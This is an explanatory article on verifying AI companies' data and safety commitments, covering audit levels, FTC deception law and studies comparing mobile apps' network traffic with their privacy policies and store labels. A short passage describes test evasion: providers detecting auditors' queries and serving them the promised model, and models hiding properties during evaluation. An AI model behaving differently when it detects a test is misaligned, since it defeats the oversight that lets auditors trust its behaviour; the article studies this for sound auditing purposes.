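# Checking AI Developers' Data and Safety Commitments Against What They Do

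## What can be checked from outside, and what counts as a breach

AI companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, describe their own conduct in privacy policies, help pages, technical documentation and pledges to governments. They also publish safety frameworks, which list the dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Any published statement by a company about what it does or will do is a commitment, whether the company volunteered it or a law required it. The records that would show whether a company keeps its commitments (server logs, training data, test results, internal decisions) are mostly held inside the company. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) warned that outsiders often lack the means to tell whether a developer acts on its stated principles. Whether they can tell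 depends on the commitment, because only some commitments leave traces that an outsider with ordinary equipment can detect.

### What companies commit to

Commitments about user data cover what a company collects, who receives it and how long the company keeps it. For instance, OpenAI promises in its *US privacy policy* (2026) to delete Temporary Chats, which do not appear in the user's history, within 30 days. Commitments about training data cover what goes into the models. OpenAI says on its help page *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* that it will not use these chats to improve its models while they remain temporary. It also tells business customers that it does not train on their data by default.

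Customers who build software on a model also rely on the company's commitment about which model it serves. Anthropic states in its developer documentation that it does not change the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or configuration behind an existing model ID, and that an updated version gets a new ID. It adds that the infrastructure around the model, such as the request router and the safety classifier, can change. A customer could therefore notice different behaviour under the same ID even if Anthropic had not broken this commitment.

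The 2023 White House commitments include examples on testing and safeguards, and on resources and governance. Fifteen leading AI companies agreed to eight of them. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), the sixth covers public reporting on models' capabilities and safety, and the seventh includes empowering internal trust and safety teams. Anyone can look up whether a report exists, but it is much harder to establish whether a team has power, and the word "empower" doesn't specify a budget, headcount or right of veto to measure that against.

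### Three steps, and why the first often decides the result

To check a commitment, someone has to state it precisely enough that it could be false, observe what the company does, and compare the two. Brundage and colleagues define verifiable claims as falsifiable statements whose likelihood people can assess using evidence and arguments. Their list of typical developer claims starts with a promise to follow data-usage protocols that the developer has already specified. It ends with a promise to act broadly in line with society's interests, and it is hard to think of an observation that would contradict that promise.

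The retention section of OpenAI's privacy policy contains both a vague commitment and a precise one. In the vague one, OpenAI promises to keep personal data "for only as long as we need" to provide its services, or for other legitimate business purposes such as resolving disputes. If a regulator found a five-year-old conversation on OpenAI's servers, that would not contradict the commitment, because OpenAI judges what it needs and the list of purposes is open-ended. In the precise one, OpenAI promises to delete Temporary Chats within 30 days unless it has to retain them for safety or legal reasons. A temporary chat still on the server on day 31 would be a breach unless OpenAI could point to a safety or legal reason for keeping it, and whether that reason exists can also be checked.

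An ordinary user cannot observe either outcome, because deletion happens on machines the user cannot inspect. But an auditor or a court that gets access knows what to look for if the sentence is precise.

A single adverb can also put a promise beyond outside checking. In Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026 after weeks of complaints about its programming tool, the company wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models. It traced the complaints to three changes:

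- On March 4 it lowered the tool's default reasoning effort from high to medium. Its internal tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits. It explained the change to users in the product and reversed it on April 7.
- On March 26 it shipped a change with a bug that kept discarding Claude's earlier reasoning in sessions that had once sat idle for over an hour. It fixed the bug on April 10.
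- On April 16 it added an instruction to be brief, which one later evaluation linked to a 3% drop in performance. It removed the instruction on April 20.

The first change was a deliberate trade of quality for speed, and the second was an accident. Whether the first breaks the promise depends on whether "our models" means the weights, which stayed the same, or the product people were using. Someone measuring outputs from outside could have documented the decline but not whether it was intended. Anthropic had issued almost the same denial in September 2025, in *Model output quality* (2025), which reported two bugs that had worsened some responses.

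The comparison in the third step can also have results other than "kept" or "broken". Privacy researchers who compare apps' behavior with their privacy policies use five categories, depending on whether the policy discloses a practice exactly, discloses it in broad terms, omits it, denies it, or both discloses and denies it.

### Where an observer can stand

The second step, observation, depends on the vantage point, the place from which someone gathers evidence.

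| Vantage point | What an observer can record there | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| A user's device | Which types of data an app or web page sends, and to which companies | What the recipients do with the data afterwards |
| A website's server | Which companies' crawlers fetched which pages, and when | Whether the pages ended up in a training set |
| A model's outputs | Answers to chosen prompts, and statistical signs of which model gave them or what text it learned from | The company's reasons, and behaviour that the prompts do not bring out |
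| Published documents | What a company promised, what it reports having done, and when it changed the wording | Whether the reports are true |
| Signed statements from hardware (attestations) | Which software runs on a particular machine | What the company does on other machines |
| The inside of the company | Logs, test records, decisions, interviews with staff | Whatever lies outside the access that the company grants |

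*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) divides the inside access in the last row into four assurance levels. At the lowest, auditors spend a few weeks or months testing one system through its programming interface, with a small amount of non-public information, and largely accept what the company tells them. They can find dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out, but not intentional concealment. At the second level, they spend months on the audit, read internal safety documents and training logs, interview staff and rerun a sample of the company's own evaluations. This lets them catch a company that selected its most favourable results, but they could still miss a hidden training run.

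Only the third and fourth levels, with full access to the models and continuous monitoring, are meant to deal with a company that tries to deceive its auditors. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues considered neither feasible yet. They estimated, with great uncertainty, that an audit would cost $300,000–$600,000 at the lowest level and several million dollars a year at the top two.

### Checking a text against a text, and against conduct

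Many published checks fall entirely within the row for documents because they only compare one text with another, such as a policy with a help page, this year's framework with last year's, or a pledge with the report that should fulfil it. These comparisons take little effort, anyone can repeat them, and they do produce findings. In its privacy policy, OpenAI commits to removing deleted data from its systems within 30 days, with exceptions. In *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the company says it "schedules" a deleted chat for permanent deletion within 30 days, which could mean either that the chat will be deleted by then or only that its deletion will be scheduled by then. Reading the two pages is enough to find this ambiguity, but it provides no evidence of what has happened to any particular chat.

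Checking whether a company does what it says requires evidence other than the company's own documents. In Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels, an auditor at the lowest level can detect glaring gaps between a company's stated policies and its documentation. Gaps between the documentation and actual practice become detectable only at the second level, and only in the areas the auditor examines. A company that carefully documents a procedure but doesn't follow it would therefore pass the lowest-level audit.

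When a company promises to publish something, checking what it has published also checks what it has done. If it promises a safety report with each new model and releases a model without one, it has breached that commitment. Checking whether the company ran the tests as described in a published report still requires examining its conduct.

### Why most checks are one-sided

If a company promises never to do something, one confirmed case shows that it broke the promise. Testing that finds no cases is much weaker evidence that the company kept it, because breaches may have occurred in situations nobody tested, but it does limit how common they can be.

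If breaches occur at a rate *p* and the tester draws *n* cases independently at random, the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small *p*, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*. With 0 breaches in 300 tests, the bound is about 3/300, or 1%. Medical researchers apply the same rule to side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* cautions that detecting zero events does not show that a treatment is free of the effect.

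On a service that handles ten million conversations a day, a breach rate of one per cent would mean 100,000 breaches daily. Lowering the upper bound on that rate to 0.01% takes 30,000 tests that find no breach.

The bound also assumes that each test would detect a breach if one occurred. If a test detects only half of them, 300 clean results support a bound of 2%, not 1%. Audits of model providers have this problem. Many companies sell access to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and a provider can save money by answering some requests with a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026) treats a small share of substituted answers as the hard and economically relevant case. If the share is 1%, 300 random requests will include at least one substituted answer about 95% of the time, but the auditor still has to recognise it from the text alone.

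An honest provider can appear to be in breach because it runs the promised model on different hardware or with different settings from the auditor's copy. *API-TAIL* warns that comparing a provider with a single reference copy confuses such choices with substituting a different model. A 2025 audit by Gao and colleagues, cited in *AgentProv* (2026), flagged 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models because their answers differed statistically from the reference model's. Some providers may run a quantized version, which stores the weights at lower precision to cut costs. Whether that breaks a promise depends on what the provider said it was selling.

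### When the tested party can recognise the test

The 3/*n* bound holds only if the tested cases are a fair sample of all cases. They are not a fair sample if the tested party can tell a test from ordinary use and behaves differently. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States with software that detected an emissions test and turned the full emissions controls on only during the test. The US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports that the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the standard in normal driving. More laboratory tests would have tightened the bound for the cars' behavior in laboratories, but not for normal driving.

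A dishonest AI provider could similarly spot an auditor's specially constructed queries and route them to the promised model while sending everyone else's to a cheaper one, as *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) points out. The proposed test needs only one answer per prompt from the provider. The auditor ranks it among many answers to the same prompt from a trusted copy of the promised model. If the provider serves that model, the ranks should spread evenly from lowest to highest, and a pile-up at one end points to a different model. The test requires a trusted copy, which outsiders can get only for open-weight models.

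Sometimes the model itself recognises the test. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that a model that hides a property during evaluation leaves the same record as one that never had it, so no number of clean tests can establish that a model has no hidden objective. They limit the argument to high-consequence claims that a model lacks some property, and accept that testing outputs is often adequate for narrower matters such as demographic bias or whether a model has a given capability. They propose giving evaluators access to the model's internal computations, but consider the methods for reading these too immature to settle the matter alone.

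### When a false statement becomes a deceptive practice

Breaking a promise is not always unlawful, but in the United States it can violate Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive acts or practices. The FTC enforces this law and set out its test for deception in a 1983 letter to Congress, the *Policy Statement on Deception*. Under that test, a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer chooses or does regarding a product. The FTC presumes that express claims are material and counts failure to perform promised services among deceptive practices. It does not have to show that a statement fooled anyone.

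Vague wording protects a company less from the FTC than from a technical check. If a statement conveys two meanings to reasonable consumers and one is false, the FTC holds the seller liable for the false one. It generally does not pursue obvious exaggeration that ordinary consumers do not take seriously. A phrase like "as long as we need" would therefore be judged by what a reasonable user understands it to mean, and a company could lose on that point even though no engineer could have tested the phrase.

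In January 2024 the FTC applied these principles to companies that offer AI models as a service. According to the legal blog Inside Global Tech (2024), which summarised the agency's post, these companies risk enforcement if they misrepresent how they use customer data or omit material facts about it. The warning covers promises not to train on customers' data. MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises* quotes the agency as holding companies to their commitments "regardless of how or where the commitment was made", so a sentence on a help page can count as a commitment.

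The FTC warned on its technology blog that a company may act unfairly or deceptively if it adopts more permissive data practices and tells consumers only through a quiet, retroactive change to its policy. It cited its case against Gateway Learning, the seller of "Hooked on Phonics", which had changed its privacy policy to let it share customers' data without notifying them or getting their consent. For anyone checking a privacy promise, the most important wording is the one in force when the company collected the data, so dated copies of old policies are evidence.

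Safety commitments fit this law less well. The FTC treats claims that significantly involve health or safety as material, but a pledge to the White House about securing model weights is only remotely connected to a consumer's decision to buy a subscription. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, directly addresses large developers' safety frameworks.

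## Android apps whose traffic was compared with their privacy policies

*SoK* (Pan, LaChance and colleagues, 2026), a review of 290 papers, found that research on whether software matches its privacy documents concentrates on mobile apps. Apps are convenient to test because they run on hardware the researcher owns, which lets the researcher read their code and record what they send. Most developers also publish a privacy policy to compare the results with.

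Snapchat once told users in its privacy policy, "We do not ask for, track, or access any location-specific information," while its Android app was sending analytics companies location data derived from Wi-Fi networks and cell towers. This came out only because a researcher was looking into how the app deleted data. The FTC investigated and ordered Snapchat to set up a comprehensive privacy program.

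### Reading an app's code

In 2017, Zimmeck, Wang and colleagues automatically searched 17,991 free Android apps for discrepancies between the apps' code and their privacy policies (*Automated Analysis of Privacy Requirements for Mobile Apps*). They used static analysis, which examines a program's code without running it. To decide whether an app shares device identifiers, for example, their system looked for calls to the Android function that returns the phone's identifier. It then checked whether the call came from one of ten popular third-party libraries (ready-made code from another company, used for instance to show advertisements or count users) and whether the app had the permission the call requires. The researchers used machine-learning classifiers, trained on policies that law students had annotated, to assess whether the app's policy disclosed the practice.

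The code analysis took about six seconds per app. Of 9,050 apps with policies, as many as 41% could have been collecting location data without disclosing it, and 17% could have been sharing that data with third parties.

An app may contain code that it never runs, so finding code that could collect data doesn't prove that the app collects it. Zimmeck and colleagues examined 40 apps by hand, partly by decrypting their traffic. Of the 15 apps that the system had flagged for undisclosed location collection, only 8 were flagged correctly. The researchers attributed the errors to including too many functions that apps only occasionally use to collect location. A tool with that error rate can't establish a violation, but it can help a lawyer decide where to look first. The team built a version for the office of California's Attorney General to evaluate.

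Static analysis misses things too. Some developers scramble their code to make it hard to read, and some advertising libraries collect location only if a setting on a server enables it, which the code on the phone does not reveal. Researchers can instead use dynamic analysis, which means running the app and recording what it sends. The recording shows that a transmission happened and where it went, but it covers only what the app did during that run. If the app sends a user's phone number only after they create an account, a test that never gets past the login screen will miss it. Static analysis therefore tends to report too much and dynamic analysis too little, although both can err in either direction.

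### Intercepting an app's traffic

*Won't Somebody Think of the Children?* (Reyes et al., 2018) used dynamic analysis to look for violations of the US children's privacy law in thousands of children's apps. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Andow, Mahmud et al., 2020) took traffic data gathered with the same method and added PoliCheck, a tool that automatically compares the traffic with privacy policies.

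The test phones ran a modified version of Android that logged every time an app read a sensitive value, such as the phone's location or its IMEI, a serial number that identifies the handset. The researchers therefore knew exactly which values to look for. They routed the phones' traffic through Android's interface for virtual private networks, which lets software on the phone intercept what apps send. Most of that traffic is encrypted, so they also installed their own root certificate, which makes the phone accept the interception software as the server an app is contacting. The software can then decrypt and record each message before passing it on.

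A program called Monkey pressed buttons and entered input at random, because there were tens of thousands of apps, too many to test by hand. The researchers then searched the recorded traffic for the sensitive values, including encoded and hashed versions. Each match identified a type of data and the internet address it was sent to, for example an advertising ID (an identifier advertisers use to follow a device across apps) sent to cdp.cloud.unity3d.com.

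Privacy policies mention companies rather than internet addresses, so Andow and colleagues next had to identify the company behind each destination. They compiled the domains of 144 advertisers and 40 analytics providers. They identified first-party traffic, meaning data sent to the app's own developer, by comparing the destination with the app's internal name. For example, an app named com.walmart.android that contacts analytics.mobile.walmart.com is sending data to Walmart. They also counted a destination as first-party if it shared a domain with the app's privacy policy page. They discarded any transmission they could not attribute to a company.

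### Turning policies into statements

PoliCheck analyses the policies with PolicyLint, an earlier program that uses the grammar of each sentence to extract who collects or shares which data, and whether the sentence affirms or denies it. "We will share your personal information with advertisers" becomes two statements, (we, collect, personal information) and (advertisers, collect, personal information). PoliCheck records only who may receive each type of data, because the traffic on a phone can't show who later passes data to whom.

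Formally, an app is a pair *a* = (*F*, *P*), where *F* is the set of data flows observed in its traffic and *P* is the set of statements extracted from its policy. Each flow is a pair *f* = (*e*, *d*), where *e* is the entity that receives the data and *d* is the type of data. Each policy statement is a triple *p* = (*e*, *c*, *d*), where *c* is either "collect" or "not collect".

Policies rarely use the same words as network records, so the tool also needs to know which terms include which others. It has one ranking for data and one for recipients. An IMEI is a kind of device identifier, and AdMob, Google's advertising network, is a kind of advertiser. The broadest terms, at the top, are "information" and "anyone". Writing *x* ⊑ *y* for "*x* is the same as *y* or a kind of *y*", the statements relevant to a flow are

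*P_f* = { *p* in *P* : *f.d* ⊑ *p.d* and *f.e* ⊑ *p.e* }.

In words, a statement counts only if it covers both the data and the recipient. The classification then depends on what *P_f* contains.

| Disclosure | Rule | One of the apps |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | *P_f* affirms the flow in exact terms and contains no denial | Dr. Panda Town sent an advertising ID to Unity, and its policy names both |
| Vague | *P_f* affirms the flow only in broader terms and contains no denial | Elite Killer: SWAT sent an advertising ID to Tapjoy; its policy mentions "a device identifier" and "the advertiser" |
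| Omitted | *P_f* is empty | Flash Emoji Keyboard sent identifiers to Avazu |
| Incorrect | *P_f* contains only denials, or a broad affirmation with a narrower denial that covers the flow | Furby BOOM! sent the IMEI to Unity; its policy denies sending the device ID to any third party |
| Ambiguous | *P_f* contains a statement that contradicts another one in the policy | Flip Diving sent an advertising ID to AdColony; its policy both affirms and denies that advertisers get users' data |

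PoliCheck treats clear and vague disclosures as consistent with the policy and the other three as inconsistent.

Whether a disclosure is incorrect or ambiguous depends on which statement is broader, the one affirming collection or the one denying it. If a policy says "we collect device information, but not your IMEI" and the app sends the IMEI, the disclosure is incorrect because the app broke a stated exception. If the policy says "we do not collect device information" in one place and "we collect your IMEI" in another, the disclosure is ambiguous because a reader can't tell which statement to believe. Overlapping categories can also create ambiguity. Flurry sells both advertising and analytics, so a policy is ambiguous about Flurry if it says analytics providers collect data but advertisers do not.

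Vague disclosures also get two scores from 0 to 1, one for the recipient and one for the data. Each score is the number of steps from the exact term up to the policy's term, divided by the total number of steps from the exact term to the top of the hierarchy via the policy's term. If the policy's term is two steps above the exact term and one step below the top, the score is 2/(2 + 1), or about 0.67. The term "third party" usually scores about 0.67.

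### The emoji keyboard, step by step

Flash Emoji Keyboard & Themes had more than 50 million downloads on Google Play. When it requested ads from the company Avazu, it sent the phone's Android ID and IMEI (both device identifiers) and the user's phone number to api.c.avazunativeads.com. That gives three flows: (Avazu, Android ID), (Avazu, IMEI) and (Avazu, phone number).

The closest sentence in the policy reads, in part, "we automatically record and upload information from your device", and its examples include device identifiers. As a statement, this is (we, collect, device identifiers). For the IMEI flow, the data matches because an IMEI is a kind of device identifier, but the recipient does not match because Avazu is not a kind of "we". The statement is therefore not in *P_f*. No other sentence covers both the data and the recipient for any of the three flows, so *P_f* is empty each time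 and all three disclosures are omitted.

Small changes to the policy would have changed the result, even if the app's behavior had stayed the same. PoliCheck would have classified the IMEI flow as a vague disclosure if the developer had written that advertisers may receive device identifiers, as a clear one if the developer had named Avazu and the IMEI, and as an incorrect one if the developer had promised not to share device identifiers with third parties. PoliCheck measures how honestly and precisely a developer describes its data sharing, so an app can score perfectly while sending advertisers all the data it can collect, as long as its policy discloses this clearly.

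### What PoliCheck found

Andow and colleagues started with the top 100 free apps in each of Google Play's 35 categories in February 2019, plus about 42,000 apps chosen at random. After they removed apps that sent no tracked data and apps without a usable English policy, 13,796 apps with 45,603 flows remained. Disclosures were vague for 25,578 of these flows, omitted for 14,409, ambiguous for 3,463, incorrect for 1,930, and clear for 223, or about 0.5%.

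Up to 42.4% of the apps had at least one data flow that their privacy policies omitted or disclosed incorrectly. For 719 apps (5.2%), the policy denied a flow that the researchers had recorded.

Developers were especially vague about which other companies received data. Of 42,592 data flows to third parties, only seven were clearly disclosed. About 80% of the apps with vague third-party disclosures sent data to four or fewer companies, so most of them could have listed every recipient in a sentence and updated the list when their partners changed. But a vague disclosure may satisfy the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires developers to disclose "recipients or categories of recipients".

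A cruder check on traffic data from the same project gave a much lower rate. In *On The Ridiculousness of Notice and Consent* (2019), Okoyomon, Samarin and colleagues searched the policies of 68,051 apps for any mention of third parties and found that 10.5% of the apps sent identifiers to third parties that their policies did not mention. An app passed this test if its policy referred to "partners" even once, whereas PoliCheck also requires a statement that covers the particular data.

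Andow and colleagues also measured how much the recipient matters by turning off parts of their model. It wrongly passed third-party flows in 38.4% of apps when it ignored both the recipient and denials, and in 32.2% when it ignored only the recipient. They presented these as the errors earlier tools would make, which is somewhat unfair to Zimmeck and colleagues. The 2017 system distinguished collection by the app from sharing with third parties, although it did not match each company with the policy's wording. The percentages come from simplified versions of PoliCheck, and nobody reran the older tools on the same apps.

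### How far to trust the 42.4%

The researchers measured PoliCheck's precision, the share of its classifications that were right, by reading the policies for a sample of 180 flows. They set aside 27 flows that they could not judge with confidence. PoliCheck was right about 139 of the remaining 153, or 90.8%.

The tool was less accurate than that average on omissions. It was right about only 18 of 25 (72%), compared with 86 of 90 consistent disclosures and 35 of 38 incorrect ones. With just 25 cases, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 88%. Omissions also account for most of the headline result. Of the roughly 5,850 apps in the 42.4%, at most 719 are there because of an incorrect disclosure. The 5.2% figure for apps that denied a flow is better supported.

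The false omissions mostly came from policies that spread the relevant information over several sentences or sections. One example was the policy for Ant Smasher, a game with more than 100 million downloads and a rating suitable for children, which had 17 omitted disclosures. The developer mentioned identifying "other sorts of information arising from your device" and promised not to disclose data without consent, except to service providers that "enable the existence" of its apps. This wording might cover selling data to advertisers. The researchers thought a legal expert would have to decide whether it does, which arguably means the policy is too unclear for ordinary readers.

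In 63.4% of the incorrect disclosures, the policy denied that third parties collect "personally identifiable information". The traffic mostly contained advertising IDs and Android IDs, and many developers do not think these identify a person. Andow and colleagues count them as identifying because 74.7% of the companies that received advertising IDs also received a permanent identifier, which lets them keep tracking a device after its user resets the advertising ID. European and Californian privacy law supports this reading. Someone who rejects it would have to discard a large part of the 5.2%.

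The tool also drops the conditions attached to a promise. Nazara Games, which publishes games with ratings suitable for children, accounted for 75 incorrect disclosures across eight apps. Its policy promised not to sell or rent personal information to third parties "for marketing purposes without your consent". The triple leaves out both the marketing purpose and the exception for consent. Nazara may well have broken the promise, since a child tapping a button is unlikely to count as valid consent, but the traffic alone doesn't prove that.

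Bui, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Consistency Analysis of Data-Usage Purposes in Mobile Apps*, extended PoliCheck's model to include purposes. Their example is a promise not to share personal information with third parties "for their own direct marketing purposes". A tool that ignores purposes treats this as a promise not to share at all, and so reports a contradiction with all other sentences about sharing. Two annotators read 108 policies in full and found 189 pairs of contradictory sentences. PolicyLint found 10% of these pairs, and only 19% of the pairs it reported were real contradictions. The new tool, PurPliance, found 50%, and 95% of its reports were correct. PolicyLint's errors matter for PoliCheck's ambiguous category, which depends on PolicyLint's analysis of the policies and which Andow and colleagues left out of their precision check.

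PurPliance found inconsistencies in 69.66% of about 23,100 apps. PoliCheck's figure was 42.4%, but PurPliance checks more, so the increase does not mean that apps got worse. Traffic is also much less reliable evidence of why an app sent data than of what it sent. PurPliance has to guess the purpose from the data and its destination, and the classifier that does this scored 79% on a standard measure that combines precision and recall.

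Some contradictions would not show up in any set of triples. *Privacy Washing* (Brackin, 2026) gives the example of a policy that promises "we do not sell your personal information" and elsewhere describes disclosing identifiers to advertising partners. Both statements can be true and still mislead a reader. The FTC's reasonable-consumer test comes closer to addressing this problem than PoliCheck's logic does.

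The tests tracked data leaving the phone, not what developers did with it afterwards. Only 622 apps, or 4.5%, sent no data to third parties during the tests, and the policies of 249 of those still mentioned possible sharing. The developers of those 249 apps may have passed the data on from their own servers.

### Spanish apps and app logs in 2026

Moran, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) used the same basic method in *Enabling Multilingual Privacy Policy Audits*, running 2,611 apps from the Spanish Google Play store on three phones. Each app sat idle for two minutes, and then Monkey sent it automated input for three. Some apps now accept only one particular certificate, which prevents simple interception, so the researchers altered the apps' security checks while the apps were running.

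The method for reading policies has changed more. The team used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, instead of a grammar-based program to list the categories of data that each policy declares. Earlier tools needed a new set of annotated policies for every language. GPT-4o scored between 0.91 and 0.94, on a scale where 1 is perfect, across policies translated into the EU's 24 official languages.

Of 2,187 apps with a valid policy, 491 (22.5%) sent at least one kind of data that the policy did not declare. The rate was 37.6% for apps with Spanish policies and 13.3% for apps with English ones. Moran and colleagues warn against concluding that the language causes the difference, because almost all public-sector apps have Spanish policies and these apps had more omissions (49.5%, against 15.1% for commercial apps). A rough calculation from their counts gives a rate among commercial apps of about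 22% with Spanish policies and 13% with English ones. This gap is less than half the original one, and it may reflect differences between the kinds of companies that write in each language.

An audit limited to English would have missed nearly all of the public-sector apps, the group with the highest omission rate. However, more than 95% of the items these apps failed to declare were fairly mundane, consisting of the phone's model and software build number. Only 0.5% of apps sent location data without declaring it.

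The 22.5% is not directly comparable with PoliCheck's 42.4%, so the lower figure does not show that developers have become more honest. PoliCheck did not look for model and build numbers, and it counted only apps that sent tracked data. Among the Spanish store's apps that sent any personal data, the omission rate was 39.3%. The 2026 audit is also less demanding than PoliCheck in one respect, because it does not check who receives the data. If a developer declares that it collects device identifiers itself, the audit accepts the same identifiers going to an advertiser, so it would have passed the emoji keyboard's IMEI flow.

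*Do Privacy Policies Match with the Logs?* (Chen, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) examined the diagnostic messages that apps write on the phone while they run, rather than their network traffic. One tester used each of 1,000 apps for 15 minutes, which produced almost 87 million log entries. The researchers found sensitive information in the logs of 607 apps, and only four of those apps had policies that covered what was found.

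This finding supports a weaker conclusion than the traffic studies do, even though it sounds worse. Writing data to a phone's log does not transmit it, and the study did not record whether the entries ever left the device. The researchers used a command that records messages from the whole phone, and some of the email addresses they found did not belong to their test accounts and seemed to be left over from earlier activity. They also counted a policy as having no disclosure if it did not mention logging, even if the developer disclosed elsewhere that it collects the same data. The study does show that 715 of the 1,000 apps had no log-related disclosure, and that anyone auditing an app should check the logs too.

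Pan and colleagues list AI platforms among the areas this research has yet to cover properly. The interception part of the method is easy to apply to AI chatbots, whose apps and websites also send data to advertisers and analytics companies. App stores have also added privacy labels, which are short standard forms that developers fill in themselves. Researchers can compare the traffic with these labels, which are simpler than policies.

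### Flo: from a traffic test to a jury verdict

These percentages have no legal effect by themselves. The case of Flo, a period-tracking app with more than 100 million users, shows what is needed for recorded traffic to lead to a sanction.

In February 2019 the *Wall Street Journal* published the results of traffic tests on more than 70 popular apps. When a user entered in the Flo app that she was having her period or wanted to become pregnant, the app sent this information to Facebook, along with an advertising identifier that could link it to her device. Flo had promised in its privacy policy not to share information about users' cycles and pregnancies with third parties, which makes this an incorrect disclosure in PoliCheck's terms.

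PoliCheck would probably have missed the health information that Flo sent to Facebook. It searches for a fixed list of identifiers and contact details, so it could have reported that Flo sent an advertising ID. But the health information was in the names Flo gave to events in the app, such as "R_PREGNANCY_WEEK_CHOSEN". To find it, someone has to use the app as a customer would and then read the data it sends.

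The FTC filed a complaint in January 2021, alleging that Flo had deceived its users by passing health data to Facebook, Google and other companies. Flo settled without admitting wrongdoing or paying a fine. The final order, from June 2021, required it to get users' consent before sharing health information, notify affected users, instruct the recipients to destroy the data and obtain an independent review of its privacy practices.

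Users also brought a class action against Flo and the companies that received the data. Google agreed to pay $48 million and Flo $8 million to settle. Meta, Facebook's parent company, went to trial, and in August 2025 a federal jury in San Francisco found it liable under California's wiretapping law for intentionally eavesdropping on or recording users' communications with the app without their consent. Meta disputed the verdict.

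Flo's privacy policy and the app's traffic provided most of the evidence needed against Flo, because the company had promised not to send the data and then sent it. Meta had made no such promise in Flo's policy, so the users had to prove what Meta intended and that they had not consented. Traffic records can show that data reached a company, but they cannot prove either of those things. The verdict came six and a half years after the newspaper's test.

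## App-store privacy labels that developers fill in themselves

Apple added privacy labels to its App Store in December 2020, and Google followed in 2022 with the Data Safety section on Google Play. Developers fill in the label by choosing answers from fixed lists, and users can read it on an app's store page before installing the app.

### What the forms ask and what the stores check

Apple's form has four headings: data used to track the user, data linked to the user, data not linked to the user, and "Data Not Collected". Developers who collect data also choose from six purposes, such as analytics or third-party advertising, and from 32 data items, such as email address or precise location. Apple counts data as collected if the app sends it off the device and the developer or its partners can access it for an extended period. Developers must declare every purpose, and they are responsible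 for data collected by other companies' code inside their app.

Google's form has 14 categories covering 38 types of data (Khatun, Noureddine and colleagues, 2026, *Disclosure Divergence*). Developers declare separately what they collect and what they share with third parties. Google doesn't count sending data to a service provider as sharing if the provider processes it only on the developer's behalf. A developer can therefore send usage data to an analytics company and correctly declare that it shares nothing. The exemption doesn't apply if the analytics company combines data from many customers to build advertising profiles, but the developer may not know that the company does this.

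Apple stated that it had not verified developers' privacy labels, according to the 2022 preprint of *Lalaine*, a study of iPhone apps by Xiao, Li and colleagues. Khatun and colleagues report that Google emphasizes that it does not systematically verify them either. Google treats an inaccurate label as a deceptive practice under its store rules, and some developers have received notices to correct theirs. But *The Effect of Platform Policies on App Privacy Compliance* (Alomar, Reardon and colleagues, 2025) describes the evidence that Google audits what apps transmit as anecdotal.

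### Comparing iPhone apps' traffic with their labels

Xiao and colleagues downloaded 366,685 apps from the US App Store between October 2021 and April 2022. That was far more than they could run, so they first searched each app's code for functions that return sensitive data and compared its privacy label with its privacy policy. They then sampled 6,332 apps that contained such functions or whose label and policy disagreed. They could not fully test 1,230 of these, for instance because some would not run on modified phones, which left 5,102.

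Their system, Lalaine, ran each app for three minutes on an iPhone with Apple's restrictions removed, pressing buttons automatically. They searched the decrypted traffic for sensitive values using PoliCheck's method, and for 197 keywords, such as "blood_type", to catch data that users type in.

The researchers trained a classifier to infer the purpose of each transmission. Its clues include which company's code requested the data, which server received it and how often the app requested it. If an advertising library reads an advertising ID and sends it to an advertising network, the purpose is probably advertising. The researchers checked 1,000 of the classifier's answers by hand and found 94.3% correct. They used the recipient only as a clue to purpose, because Apple does not ask developers to name recipients on its form.

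A label is a set of pairs (*d*, *q*), where *d* is a data item and *q* is a purpose the developer declares for it. A data flow is also a pair (*d*, *q*), but its purpose is inferred from the traffic. Let *L* be the set of all purposes declared for *d*, and *T* the set of all purposes observed for it. For example, if an app sends a device ID for both analytics and third-party advertising, *T* contains those two purposes. A flow does not match the label if *q* is not in *L*, and the purposes that are in *L* determine the kind of mismatch.

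| Mismatch | Rule | What the label would contain in the example | Apps with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglect | The label has no entry for *d* | Nothing about device IDs | 3,281 (64%) |
| Contrary | *q* is not in *L*, and *L* includes a purpose that is not in *T* | Device ID, for app functionality only | 1,628 (32%) |
| Inadequate | *q* is not in *L*, but every purpose in *L* is also in *T* | Device ID, for analytics only | 677 (13%) |

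Of the 5,102 apps, 3,423 (67%) had at least one mismatch. Labels most often omitted technical details such as screen size and operating system version, followed by user IDs, device IDs and location. For 140 apps, the developer declared approximate location but the app collected precise location.

The researchers sampled groups of apps that were more likely to have problems, so the 67% does not describe the App Store as a whole. They also tested 400 apps from the group they had left out and found a mismatch in only 9.75%, compared with 66–72% in the sampled groups. The omitted group makes up almost half of the apps they downloaded. Weighting each group by its size gives a rate of roughly 40% for all 366,685 apps, assuming the tested apps were typical of their groups.

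On the apps it tested, Lalaine was more likely to miss mismatches than to report false ones. Human testers explored 81 apps thoroughly and found 122 mismatches. Lalaine found about 61% of these, and 96% of the mismatches it reported were real. It often couldn't get past login screens, and it triggered only 61% of the network traffic that human testers did.

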